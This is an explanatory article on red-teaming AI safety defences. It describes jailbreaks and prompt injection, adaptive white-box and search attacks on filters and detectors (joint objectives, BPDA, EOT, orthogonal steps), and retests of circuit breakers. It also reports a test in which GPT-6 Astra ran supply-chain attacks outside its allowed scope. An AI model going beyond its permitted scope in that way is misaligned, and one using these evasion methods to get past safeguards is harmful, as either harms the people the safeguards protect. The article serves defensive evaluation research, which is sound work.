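# Red-teaming AI safety defences: how proposed protections are attacked, and what their published claims are worth

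## What is tested when a safety defence is red-teamed?

Large language models are programs that produce text in response to written input and increasingly take actions, such as running code or sending email. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with building weapons or breaking into computers, but a user can often get an answer anyway by wording the request in the right way. Researchers call such an input a jailbreak. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in a web page or an email that the model reads while working for its user, and these instructions divert it from the user's task. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Attacker Moves Second* that jailbreaks mostly produce content that is harmful to the public, whereas injections hurt particular people, for example by leaking their private data or deleting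 their files.

Researchers have proposed many defences against both. A defence is a change to a model, or to the system around it, that someone claims will block harmful behaviour. Red-teaming, a term AI researchers borrowed from military and computer-security exercises, means acting as an attacker to learn something. In model red-teaming, testers attack a model or system to find out what harmful behaviour they can get it to show. In defence red-teaming, they attack a defended system to test whether the defence works as claimed.

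### Defences, attackers and scores

Prompting defences add text to the model's input, for example by repeating the user's request after any untrusted material. Training defences change the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, usually by showing it examples of attacks. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds or removes a chosen direction in the activations, the numbers the model computes while processing an input. Smoothing defences run the model on several randomly altered copies of the input and combine the results. Filters are separate programs, often small classifiers, that check the model's input or output and replace it with a refusal when they detect harm. Layered systems combine several of these defences. OpenAI, for example, adds classifiers and monitoring to models it has already trained to refuse.

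Almost no defence could stop every attack by every attacker, so a claim about a defence makes sense only with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants and knows, what they can access, and what resources they have. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests AI models, sets out five steps, the first of which is to write down a requirement that ideally names the threat actors.

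Attackers usually have either white-box or black-box access to a model. A white-box attacker can read the weights and internal states and compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, sometimes with the model's probability scores. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it, while a chatbot's customers have black-box access. Testers may still want white-box access to a closed product, because a failed attack is better evidence for the defence when the attacker had full access.

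Nasr and colleagues deliberately allow the attacker a lot of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all. They do not count a defence as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in a day.

A static attack comes from a fixed set, and the tester runs it without changing it for the defence under test. It is often an attack that worked on an earlier model. An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is fixed, with knowledge of how the defence works. "Adaptive" is also used in a weaker sense. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the flagship model the company released that September, includes results for "adaptive, multiturn attackers", meaning attackers that read the model's replies and adjust their next message. This is a harder test than a fixed list of prompts, but an attacker could do this without knowing that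 a defence exists.

Red-teaming studies usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted harmful tasks on which the attack succeeds. A person or another model judges whether an output counts as harmful. Model judges are cheap, but an attack can fool the judge instead of the defence, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

The ASR also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 3%, fifteen attempts give 37% and a hundred give 95%. Real attempts are not independent (some requests never get through, however often they are repeated), so the formula probably overstates the rise. Still, a rate reported without the number of attempts is hard to interpret. In its multiturn tests, OpenAI counts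 the model as successful at a budget of *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) write that jailbreak success depends on the threat model, the attempt budget, the judge and the defence setting. They avoided comparing figures across papers whose protocols measured different quantities.

### Attacking a model and attacking a defence

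The two kinds of red-teaming share most of their techniques, and both tend to produce a success rate, so their results are easy to confuse. They differ in five ways.

| | Model red-teaming | Defence red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A model or system as it stands | A change to a model or system |
| Claim on trial | None needed; the question is what harm the system can do | That the change blocks harm from a stated attacker |
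| Comparison | Optional, often with an earlier model | The same model without the defence |
| What the attacker knows | Often no more than an ordinary user | How the defence works |
| Meaning of one success | A fault to repair | A counterexample to the claim |

Testing a defence means comparing a system that has the defence with the same system without it. Someone who gets dangerous instructions out of a chatbot has found a fault, whether or not the chatbot is defended. But they cannot tell whether a defence did anything until they know how the undefended chatbot responds to the same attack.

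Attackers can learn how a defence works, because designs leak and researchers publish theirs. Computer security has a rule, from Auguste Kerckhoffs in the nineteenth century, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy understands its design. Such knowledge made a difference in tests of MELON, a defence against prompt injection. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's. If the model takes the same actions again, MELON raises an alarm, because injected instructions must have caused them. An automated search by Nasr and colleagues beat MELON 76% of the time without any explicit knowledge of the defence, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of the paper and the implementation.

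The last row of the table needs a qualification, because a single counterexample refutes only a universal claim, and authors more often report a rate. If a paper claims that a defence cuts the ASR to 3%, one successful attack is consistent with that claim. To refute it, a critic needs a better attack that succeeds much more often. If the critic fails, that does not prove the defence sound, because there may be a better attack that nobody has thought of. Nasr and colleagues argue that the most evaluators can do for a defence is to try as hard as possible to break it and fail.

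### A worked example

In an invented example, a research group has 200 harmful requests and a collection of known jailbreaks. On the undefended model, 120 of the requests (60%) succeed. The group adds its defence and runs the same jailbreaks, and 6 (3%) succeed. Then somebody studies the defence and redesigns the attack around it, and 110 (55%) succeed.

The 120 measures how much harm known attacks can get out of the undefended model, and it is the baseline for the other results. The 6 measures how well the defence stops attacks that already existed when it was built. This is useful to know, since many would-be attackers only copy what they find online. The 110 measures how well the defence works against an attacker who knows about it, and it is only slightly below the baseline. A paper that reported only the fall from 60% to 3% would describe its experiment correctly but badly mislead readers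 about how much protection the defence gives.

Some real results are more extreme than these invented numbers. Spotlighting is a prompting defence that marks the untrusted text in the input and tells the model not to obey instructions inside it. Nasr and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) against it as low as 1% with a benchmark's static attacks and above 95% with their own adaptive search.

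Is 110 at least a little better than 120? The gap is 5 percentage points. If one treats the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is √(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.55 × 0.45/200), or about 4.9 points, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of this size. (Both runs use the same 200 requests, so an analysis that pairs them request by request might be sharper.)

The comparison also omits how often the redesigned attack succeeds on the undefended model. If it succeeds on 180 requests there, the new attack is stronger against both models, and the defence reduces its successes from 180 to 110, which is a real effect, though far smaller than the one in the original paper. If it succeeds on only 112, the defence does almost nothing against it. This run is easy to leave out because attacking an undefended model with a tool made for a defended one looks like a waste of time.

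Suppose the group had instead started from a newer plain model, on which the old jailbreaks succeed for only 8 requests out of 200. If the defended version still let 6 through, the group could still report an ASR of 3%, but of the 194 requests that fail, the defence would account for two and the base model for the rest. Models do differ this much. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request that the model does not refuse counts as a success for the attacker, a filter that does nothing would have an ASR of 8.5% when attached to Astra and 41% when attached to GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader who saw only the Astra figure might well credit the filter for the low rate.

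Static attacks become a weaker test as they age. OpenAI built the static jailbreak set in its system card with attacker models it had instructed to beat earlier GPT models, and it notes that lower refusal rates for those earlier models are therefore expected. A newer model can look strong on such a set partly because the prompts weren't written to attack it.

### The test of GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off

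A prominent test from 2026 shows how easily a result about a model could be mistaken for a result about a defence. On 28 September, AISI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before the public release. AISI gave the model difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation to see whether it would attack targets outside the scope of the exercise. In the version that OpenAI describes in its system card, internet access appeared to be on by accident, earlier attempts at the task had failed, and other language models simulated the results of everything Astra did, so it could not reach any real system. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity, were off.

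A supply-chain attack inserts malicious code into software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed one, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%.

This finding is about the model and corresponds to the 120 in the worked example. It does not show whether OpenAI's safeguards work. AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block this behaviour, but the experiment did not measure how well they do so. To test the classifiers, AISI would have had to run the same simulations with them on and count how many attacks still got through, then repeat the test with an attacker who knew about the classifiers and tried to stay under their threshold.

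Given the question it was asking, AISI was nevertheless right to turn the classifiers off. With them on, a low rate could have meant either that Astra seldom attempts such attacks or that it attempts them often and the classifiers catch them, and these call for different responses. OpenAI gives a similar reason for an earlier AISI test of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, saying that the institute disabled the classifiers "to measure underlying capability".

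Testing models with their safeguards off is common. In December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) records that the safeguards were off and that AISI included this among its caveats. OpenAI's jailbreak tests in the system card also run on the main model without the production safeguards, and the company states that these tests measure only one layer of its protection.

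### Defences trained into the weights

The distinction between red-teaming a defence and red-teaming a model seems clear for a filter, which can be switched off. It is less clear for a defence that is trained into the model, because training changes the weights, and a model with different weights is arguably a different model. On this view, red-teaming a trained-in defence is the same as red-teaming a model.

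Red-teaming a defence may involve the same work as red-teaming a model, and a successful attack may produce the same transcript, but the two test different claims. Circuit breakers, for example, are a training method that pushes a model's activations away from their usual course when content is harmful. A developer can apply the method to an existing model and keep the original weights, so a tester can run the same attacks on both versions. Comparing the results tests the claim about what the training added, just as comparing a system with its filter on and off tests a claim about the filter.

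The objection has more force against commercial models, whose resistance to attack comes from the same training as the rest of their behaviour. OpenAI regards Astra's trained-in resistance as a defence, calling it the "model layer of our safeguard stack". But the public has no version of Astra that had all the same training except the part meant to resist jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol is a poor substitute because it differs from Astra in many other ways, including the composition of its training data. The rise from 59% to 91.5% is therefore good evidence that Astra resists those particular jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, but much weaker evidence about which part of the training caused the improvement.

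As a precaution, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each of its static jailbreak sets from a held-out attacker, one that had produced none of the training data. A high refusal rate on those prompts therefore cannot be mere memory of the attacks seen in training. A held-out attacker still differs from a person who has studied the training method and looks for what it missed.

If there is no otherwise identical model trained without the defence, a tester can still establish whether the model resists a particular attacker, and that requires an adaptive attack, just as testing a filter does. This may be enough for a company deciding whether to deploy the model, but a researcher deciding whether to use the same training method on another model would have to train two models that differ only in the defence, probably at a much smaller scale than Astra.

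## How is a white-box adaptive attack built?

A tester with white-box access can treat an attack as an optimisation problem. The tester chooses a loss, a number that falls as the attack gets closer to success, and changes the input step by step to lower it. To account for a defence, the tester adapts the loss, the gradient computation or the search method.

Most of the techniques come from research on image classifiers. In that field, an adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that the classifier mislabels it. Studies usually report the classifier's accuracy on attacked images, so a low figure means the attack works. They also limit how much the attacker may change an image, because otherwise the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog.

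### The basic search

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In a typical optimised jailbreak, the attacker leaves the harmful request as it is, adds some tokens after it, and looks for the added tokens that make a chosen reply most likely. If *x* is the whole input and *y* the chosen reply, the loss is

*L*(*x*) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*),

and the attacker minimises it over the added tokens only. The probability of the reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. For a reply of two tokens with probabilities 0.1 and 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. A suffix that raised the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.9 would bring the loss down to about 0.3.

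Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the best-known search of this kind, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Its target is only the opening of a reply, in which the model agrees to the request and restates it. The method relies on the fact that models tend to keep complying once they have started. A complete harmful answer would be a poor target, because a request has many possible answers and the chosen one may be unlikely under the model. It would also tie the suffix to one request, when the aim was a suffix that works for many. If the target were only the first word, a suffix could produce an agreeable start by making the model drop the harmful request altogether.

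In an image, the attacker can follow the gradient directly and shift every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Text doesn't allow this, because no token lies a small step away from another. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to make a shortlist:

1. For every position in the suffix, it uses the gradient to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would lower the loss if it stood there.
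2. It keeps the most promising tokens for each position.
3. It draws a batch of single-token swaps at random from these shortlists and runs the model on each one to get the true loss.
4. It makes the swap with the lowest loss and starts again.

In the standard set-up, GCG optimises a 20-token suffix over 500 steps and tries 512 swaps at each step, which takes 256,000 runs of the model. Nasr and colleagues cite this set-up as an example of how slow such attacks are. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about 640,000 single swaps are possible at each step, so the search tries fewer than one in a thousand of them.

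Small changes to the search can greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. AutoPrompt, an older method, picks one position in advance at each step and tries swaps only there, while GCG considers all positions. On Vicuna-7B, a small open model, Zou and colleagues got the exact harmful output they targeted in 88% of cases with GCG and 25% with AutoPrompt. A tester using only AutoPrompt would have thought the model far more resistant than it was.

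White-box access does not by itself make an attack adaptive. Running GCG unchanged against a model with a filter in front of it is a generic attack, because the filter is not part of the loss.

### Signs that a gradient is misleading

A gradient attack can fail because the defended model has no weakness within reach, or because the defence has made the gradient useless for finding a weakness that is still there. Researchers call the second case gradient masking, and it has led many authors to think that their defences worked.

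*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) measured how common masked gradients were among published defences. The researchers tested all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers argued that they would withstand white-box attackers but offered no mathematical proof. They attacked each defence under the threat model its developers had stated, on data the developers had used. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The attacks broke six of those completely, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%, and broke the seventh partially, succeeding 45% of the time. The other two used adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks against it, and the researchers could not push their accuracy below the originally reported levels. Because the researchers tested every defence of this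 type from the conference, they can't have picked out the weak ones, but the sample is small and covers only one year.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three ways a defence can deprive an attack of useful gradients. A step such as rounding has no useful gradient, so the attack gets either zero or a gradient that points in the wrong direction. A random step gives a gradient that is right for one random draw but wrong for the next. A defence that repeatedly passes its input through a network can make the gradient shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large.

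A tester can often notice the problem without knowing its cause. The study lists five warning signs:

- One large gradient step does better than many small ones. The attack with many steps is the stronger method, so if it loses, it has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, although a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.
- An attack with no limit on distortion still fails on some inputs.
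- Random guessing finds adversarial inputs where the gradient search found none.
- Raising the distortion limit does not raise the success rate.

Athalye and colleagues caution that these signs may not catch every case. The signs also apply only partly to jailbreaks. Two of them depend on a distortion limit, which an attacker typing into a chatbot does not have. The sign about black-box attacks is also weaker evidence for text, where gradient search is clumsy even on undefended models. A tester can correct for this by running both kinds of attack on the undefended model too. If the gradient attack does about as well as the black-box attack there, but much worse than it once the defence is in place, masking is a likely explanation.

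### Repairing the gradient

Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) for steps with no useful gradient. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass through the network to get the output and a backward pass to work out how each part of the input affected it. BPDA runs the real defence on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it substitutes a smoother function that behaves roughly like the defence. For the many defences that clean up an image before classification and return something close to the original, the substitute can simply return its input unchanged.

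Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. Moving a pixel from 0.61 to 0.62 changes nothing after rounding, so the true gradient is zero and the attack makes no progress. BPDA ignores the rounding on the backward pass, so its gradient shows that a brighter pixel would help. The attack raises the pixel to 0.62, then 0.63, and so on until it passes 0.65, when the rounded value jumps to 0.7 and the output changes. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at every step but points in a useful direction. The attacker still needs the real defence on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation on both passes, the attack was either ineffective or many times weaker.

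Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences, works much like the rounding example. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels both 0.64 and 0.66 become six ones followed by four zeros. The original paper tested it with an attack designed for these codes, which reduced accuracy only to 50%. BPDA reduced it to 0% under the same distortion limit. The paper also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy against its white-box attack. BPDA reduced this to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. In the original results, adversarial images made on a different model had already cut the combined defence's accuracy to 67%. This black-box attack did better than the paper's white-box attack, which is one of the warning signs.

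Randomness needs another repair, Expectation over Transformation (EOT). If the defence makes a random choice *r* each time it runs, a gradient computed from a single run tells the attacker how to beat that one choice. The attacker should instead lower the average loss over all choices, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ E[*L*(*x*, *r*)] = E[∇*L*(*x*, *r*)] ≈ (1/*n*) Σ ∇*L*(*x*, *r*ᵢ).

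At every step the attacker runs the defence *n* times with fresh random choices and averages the results. This takes *n* times as much computation, but *n* need not be large. Athalye and colleagues attacked a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network. Ten runs per step gave them useful gradients, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%.

Another of the nine defences randomly resized and then padded each image. The original evaluation used an attack on a small fixed set of resizing patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and an attack over many more patterns was dismissed as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that the first attack had failed because it was tuned to those particular patterns. With EOT they reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. Their attacker knew how the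 defence made its random choices but not what the next choice would be.

Attacking some defences requires both BPDA and EOT. One such defence rebuilds images from small patches of clean pictures, a step that is random and has no usable gradient. The paper that proposed it reported no successful white-box attack and described the secrecy of the random choices as crucial. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to approximate a gradient for the rebuilding step and EOT to average over the randomness, and could then make the classifier give any label they wanted.

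When a defence's long chain of computation makes the gradient unreliable, the attacker can use a change of variable to search only among inputs that the chain would leave unchanged. The attacker then doesn't need to compute a gradient through the chain.

### Getting past a detector

If a defence includes a detector, the attack has to do two things at once, produce the harmful behaviour and avoid detection. The usual approach is a joint objective, which adds a penalty to the harm loss:

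*J*(*x*) = *L*(*x*) + λ · max(0, *D*(*x*) − τ).

Here *D*(*x*) is the detector's score, τ is the threshold above which it blocks the input, and λ is a weight the attacker chooses. The penalty is zero below the threshold because lowering the score further gains the attacker nothing.

Suppose an attacker has two possible edits to a prompt, and the detector blocks any prompt that scores above 0.5. With edit A, the model begins the chosen reply with probability 0.9 and the detector's score is 0.8. With edit B, the probability is 0.7 and the score is 0.3. An attack that optimises only for compliance picks A, which the detector blocks. The joint objective adds a penalty for the amount by which the score exceeds the threshold, which is 0.3 for A and zero for B. With λ = 1, the objective is −ln 0.9 + 0.3, or 0.41, for A and −ln 0.7, or 0.36, for B. An attack that minimises this objective picks B,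 which passes the detector.

A badly chosen weight can make the attack fail. With λ = 0.5, A's total drops to 0.26 and the attack selects the blocked edit again. The attacker can fix this by raising λ, but only because the penalty stops at the threshold. If the penalty were simply λ · *D*(*x*), too large a weight would also make the attack fail. With λ = 10, a third edit, C, with a compliance of 0.1 and a detector score of 0.05, would total 2.8, while B would total 3.4. The attack would then select C, which passes the detector but achieves almost nothing. A failed adaptive attack that used a single weight is therefore weak evidence for a detector.

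Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated ten detectors for adversarial images by designing a loss for each one. They found that the most obvious loss often made a defence look much stronger than it was. In one case they merged the classifier and the detector into a single function, with "adversarial" as an extra label. An image that received a chosen ordinary label had therefore fooled both parts. The detector caught about 98% of attacks made without knowledge of it, but none of the attacks on the merged function. Those attacks needed only about 10% more distortion than attacks on the undefended classifier. Carlini and Wagner designed the function to keep its values on a similar scale, because no single weight can balance two loss terms when one is thousands of times larger than the other.

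On language models the joint objective has a more mixed record. GCG suffixes usually look like gibberish, so a simple filter can catch them by their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, found that such filters stopped practically all ordinary GCG attacks. They then added perplexity to GCG's loss and tried several weights. With a weight of 0.1, the suffixes nearly always passed a filter that averages over the whole prompt, but only 20% passed a stricter one that checks the prompt in short stretches. With larger weights the attack stopped working. Halving the suffix to ten tokens raised the share that passed the stricter filter to 32%.

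These results could mean that the filter is good or that GCG is bad at meeting two goals at once. Jain and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They say the defence succeeds against the optimisers available at the time and leave open whether better ones will come. Their loss also had no threshold, so the attack kept trading harmfulness for lower perplexity after it had passed the filter, which may have weakened it further. The test also covers only attacks that start from gibberish, not jailbreaks written in fluent English, which have low perplexity to begin with.

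Attackers can also avoid a fixed weight by taking each step against either the classifier or the detector instead of a weighted sum of both, as Carlini and colleagues (2021) do in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) explains that the attack targets the classifier while the classifier still labels the image correctly, and the detector while the detector still flags the image. The attack removes from each step the part that would interfere with the other goal. If *a* is the gradient for the classifier and *b* the gradient for the detector, a step against the classifier follows the part of *a* at right angles to *b*, which leaves the detector's score almost unchanged if the step is small. With this method, Carlini and colleagues reduced four image defences to 0% accuracy while the detectors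 flagged none of the attack images.

### Why authors' own adaptive attacks fall short

By 2020, researchers working on images had largely accepted that they had to test their defences adaptively. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported their results for every one. They broke all thirteen, and twelve of the teams that had built them agreed that the attacks worked. Most of the thirteen papers had included an adaptive attack, although at least two had not. The techniques needed to break the defences, including BPDA and EOT, were already well known, but the teams had used them badly.

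One of the thirteen, The Odds are Odd, detects adversarial images by adding random noise. It assumes that a little noise leaves an ordinary image's label unchanged but noticeably shifts the classifier's scores for an adversarial image. Because the defence is random, the paper tested it against an attack using EOT, and still reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues split the detector's score into two parts. One rises when noise often changes the label, and the other rises when the classifier is unusually confident in its original answer. EOT lowered the first part but raised the second, because the paper's attack had applied it to the standard loss, which rewards making the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong label.

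Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack's goal to making the classifier give the attacked image the same scores as an ordinary image of another class, so that its confidence looked normal too. This alone cut detection to 17%. When they also applied EOT, detection fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector flags harmless images.

ME-Net drops a random selection of an image's pixels, reconstructs the image from the rest and classifies the result. The original evaluation correctly used BPDA, because the reconstruction has no usable gradient, and restarted the attack many times from different points to allow for the randomness. But each step of the attack used only one random selection of pixels, so the gradient was mostly noise, and restarting didn't fix that. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient across 40 selections at every step. Accuracy under attack dropped from 35% to 15%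 for the plain version, and from 50% to 32% for a version that also used adversarial training. The same network with adversarial training alone keeps more than 40%, so adding ME-Net made it weaker.

The two groups made different mistakes, and neither is easy to spot in a paper that reports using EOT or BPDA. A useful check is whether the attack's loss is what Tramèr and colleagues call consistent, meaning that a lower loss always gives a stronger attack. The standard loss failed this test against The Odds are Odd, because the attack could keep lowering it while becoming easier to detect. GCG's loss is not strictly consistent either, since a model can begin its reply by agreeing and then refuse.

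Some of the thirteen defences retained some robustness. Even without its preprocessing, ME-Net's classifier kept about 10% accuracy under attack, which surprised Tramèr and colleagues because nobody had trained it on adversarial images. Another defence kept 37% after their best attack, down from a claimed 55%. They showed that the original figure was too high in every case, but this does not show that the underlying ideas were useless.

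### When gradients help little

Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable and generally recommend searching over text directly. They describe a loop that covers both kinds of attack and comes in four versions. In each, the attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores them by running the defended system, selects the best ones, and updates either the input or the method that produces the next candidates.

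| Version | Propose | Score | Select | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Token swaps suggested by the gradient | Loss of each swap | Swap with the lowest loss | The input |
| Reinforcement learning | Text written by an attacker model | Reward based on the system's reply | Candidates with high rewards | The attacker model's weights |
| Search | Variations on earlier candidates, written by a language model | A number and written comments from a critic model | Promising past attempts | The pool of candidates |
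| Human | Text that a person writes or edits | The person's own reading, or a judge | Whatever looks worth pursuing | The person's strategy |

GCG is an example of the gradient version. In the reinforcement learning version, the attacker model learns by trial and error from rewards. Nasr and colleagues ran 32 sessions of five rounds for each sample. In each round, the model wrote a candidate and received the system's reply and a score. They adjusted the model's weights to make it more likely to write the kind of text that had scored well. This produced 160 candidates per sample, compared with GCG's 256,000 runs, though each candidate takes more computation because a large model has to write it. The search version leaves the attacker model's weights unchanged and generates new prompts from old ones, much as a genetic algorithm does. For the human version, they held a public competition with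 over 500 participants.

An attack of this kind is adapted to a defence mainly through its score. Nasr and colleagues wrote a separate scoring function for each defence they attacked by reinforcement learning. In their search attacks on filters, they gave the attacker the detector's confidence as well as its verdict. The attacker could then learn which wordings looked less suspicious while still getting the harmful result. This is the same trade-off as in the joint objective, but without gradients. Knowledge of the defence can also be used in the proposals, as in the tests of MELON.

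Of the four versions, only the gradient version needs access to weights. A tester with full access may still do better with one of the others, and should then use it, because the purpose of the access is to find the strongest attack. Nasr and colleagues do not consider a defence robust if it fails against any one version of the loop.

### What the attacker may know

All these attacks assume that the attacker knows the defence. This follows a rule that Kerckhoffs published in an 1883 article on military cryptography. An army can replace a captured key the same day, but if its security depends on a secret design and the design leaks, it has to replace the whole system, so it is safer to rely on the secrecy of a small, replaceable part. In a random defence, the draw for each run serves as the key, so Athalye and colleagues let the attacker know how the defence draws its random numbers but not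 the numbers themselves. They hold that a convincing threat model must at least let the attacker query the model and know its architecture and training algorithm.

Jain and colleagues argue that robustness to white-box attackers is "too high a bar" in many settings, and that researchers should treat it as an aspiration. They recommend testing against an attacker who cannot access key parts of the system, such as the filter or the model's weights, because companies like OpenAI keep these secret. They add that an attacker who has the weights hardly needs a jailbreak, because further training can remove the model's refusals.

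This departs less from Kerckhoffs than it may seem to, since an attacker can know a design without having the weights. But weights make a poor key, because a company can't change them in a day and attackers can often work around not having them. Carlini and Wagner modelled an attacker who knows how the defenders trained a detector but cannot see the detector itself. This attacker trains a substitute in the same way, attacks it and tries the results on the original. In 2023, Zou and colleagues took a similar approach with language models, optimising suffixes on small open models and trying them on commercial ones. The suffixes succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% of the time against Claude. Keeping the weights secret therefore gave very uneven protection, and a developer could not have known beforehand how much.

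The other disagreement is about whether to limit the attacker's computing power. Athalye and colleagues see no point in an artificial limit, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes a second. Jain and colleagues want a limit, because attacks on language models need 100,000 to a million times as much computing power as attacks on image classifiers, so a defence that raises the requirement much further could put attacks out of reach of real attackers. Both arguments can be right, since a tenfold increase changes little for a determined attacker, while a millionfold increase may change a great deal. But a defence is only as strong as the easiest attack that works, and a tester only knows the difficulty of the attacks already tried. Gibberish suffixes that pass a perplexity filter may take a great deal of computing power to find, but this protects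 nobody if a person can spend an afternoon writing a fluent prompt that passes it.

When a product's weights are secret, a failed white-box attack is good evidence for the defence only if the attacker has checked for masked gradients. If the attack succeeds, customers may still be unable to repeat it, but the developer now knows that the defence depends at least partly on keeping the weights secret.

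## What happened when circuit breakers were attacked again?

The history of circuit breakers shows how much a white-box result can depend on the details of the attack. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) claimed that the method should protect a model even against kinds of attack not used in its training. They tested the claim with white-box attacks, found low attack success rates, and released their code and models. Other researchers attacked the same models with better searches and got much higher success rates.

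### How representation rerouting works

A jailbreak that gets a model past its initial refusal usually gets the rest of the answer too. Circuit breakers are meant to stop a harmful answer after it has begun. The main version, representation rerouting, changes the model's activations on harmful text so that the answer turns into nonsense or a refusal.

The training needs two sets of text. For the harmful set, Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and answers in many categories. They removed examples that were too similar to those in HarmBench, the benchmark of harmful requests they used for testing. A model that already refuses well rarely produces the activations they wanted to change, so in some examples they left out the request and kept only the harmful answer. The retained set, on which the model should behave as before, contains ordinary conversations,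 harmless questions that sound dangerous and, for Llama-3, examples of proper refusals.

The method then compares the original model, which stays frozen, with a copy that has small trainable additions to its weights. Each training step has three parts:

1. Both models read harmful text. If *h* is the original's activation at a chosen layer and *h*′ the copy's, the rerouting loss is *L*ₛ = max(0, cos(*h*, *h*′)).
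2. Both models read retained text. The retain loss is the distance between their activations, *L*ᵣ = ‖*h* − *h*′‖₂.
3. The training adjusts the additions to lower the weighted sum *L* = *c*ₛ*L*ₛ + *c*ᵣ*L*ᵣ.

The cosine is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If *h* is (1, 0) and *h*′ is (0.8, 0.6), the rerouting loss is 0.8, and turning *h*′ to (0, 1) brings the loss to zero. The maximum in the formula stops the training from pushing *h*′ further, towards the opposite of *h*.

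At step *t* of *T*, the weights are *c*ₛ = α(1 − *t*/2*T*) and *c*ᵣ = α*t*/2*T*. Rerouting has almost all the weight at the start, and the two losses have equal weight by the end. For the language models, Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained for 150 steps, which took 20 minutes on one GPU.

"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" argues that the method does not depend on the attack because the activations behind a harmful output are "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". A developer would then need to cover only the kinds of harmful output, not all the prompts that might produce them. But this assumes that no other activations can lead to the same output, or that training on a sample of harmful text blocks those too. One of the paper's experiments gives some reason to doubt this. It used separate models trained on six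 categories of harm, and how well each resisted requests from another category depended largely on how close that category was to its training data.

### The original tests

Zou and colleagues applied the method to two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and measured attack success rates (ASRs) on HarmBench with nine attacks and with no attack. The table gives some of the results, with the original model's rate before the arrow and the rate with circuit breakers after it.

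| Attack | What the attacker does | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sends the plain request | 57.8% → 4.9% | 12.4% → 1.2% |
| PAIR | Has a language model write and revise prompts | 69.5% → 23.3% | 18.7% → 7.5% |
| GCG | Searches for a suffix of real tokens | 88.7% → 11.2% | 44.5% → 2.5% |
| Prefilling | Writes the start of the model's reply | 95.0% → 4.9% | 84.9% → 3.3% |
| Embedding-space | Optimises input vectors directly | 92.1% → 15.7% | 80.4% → 9.6% |
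| Steering | Adds a direction to the activations | 73.7% → 6.2% | 91.2% → 8.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | | 76.7% → 9.8% | 38.1% → 3.8% |

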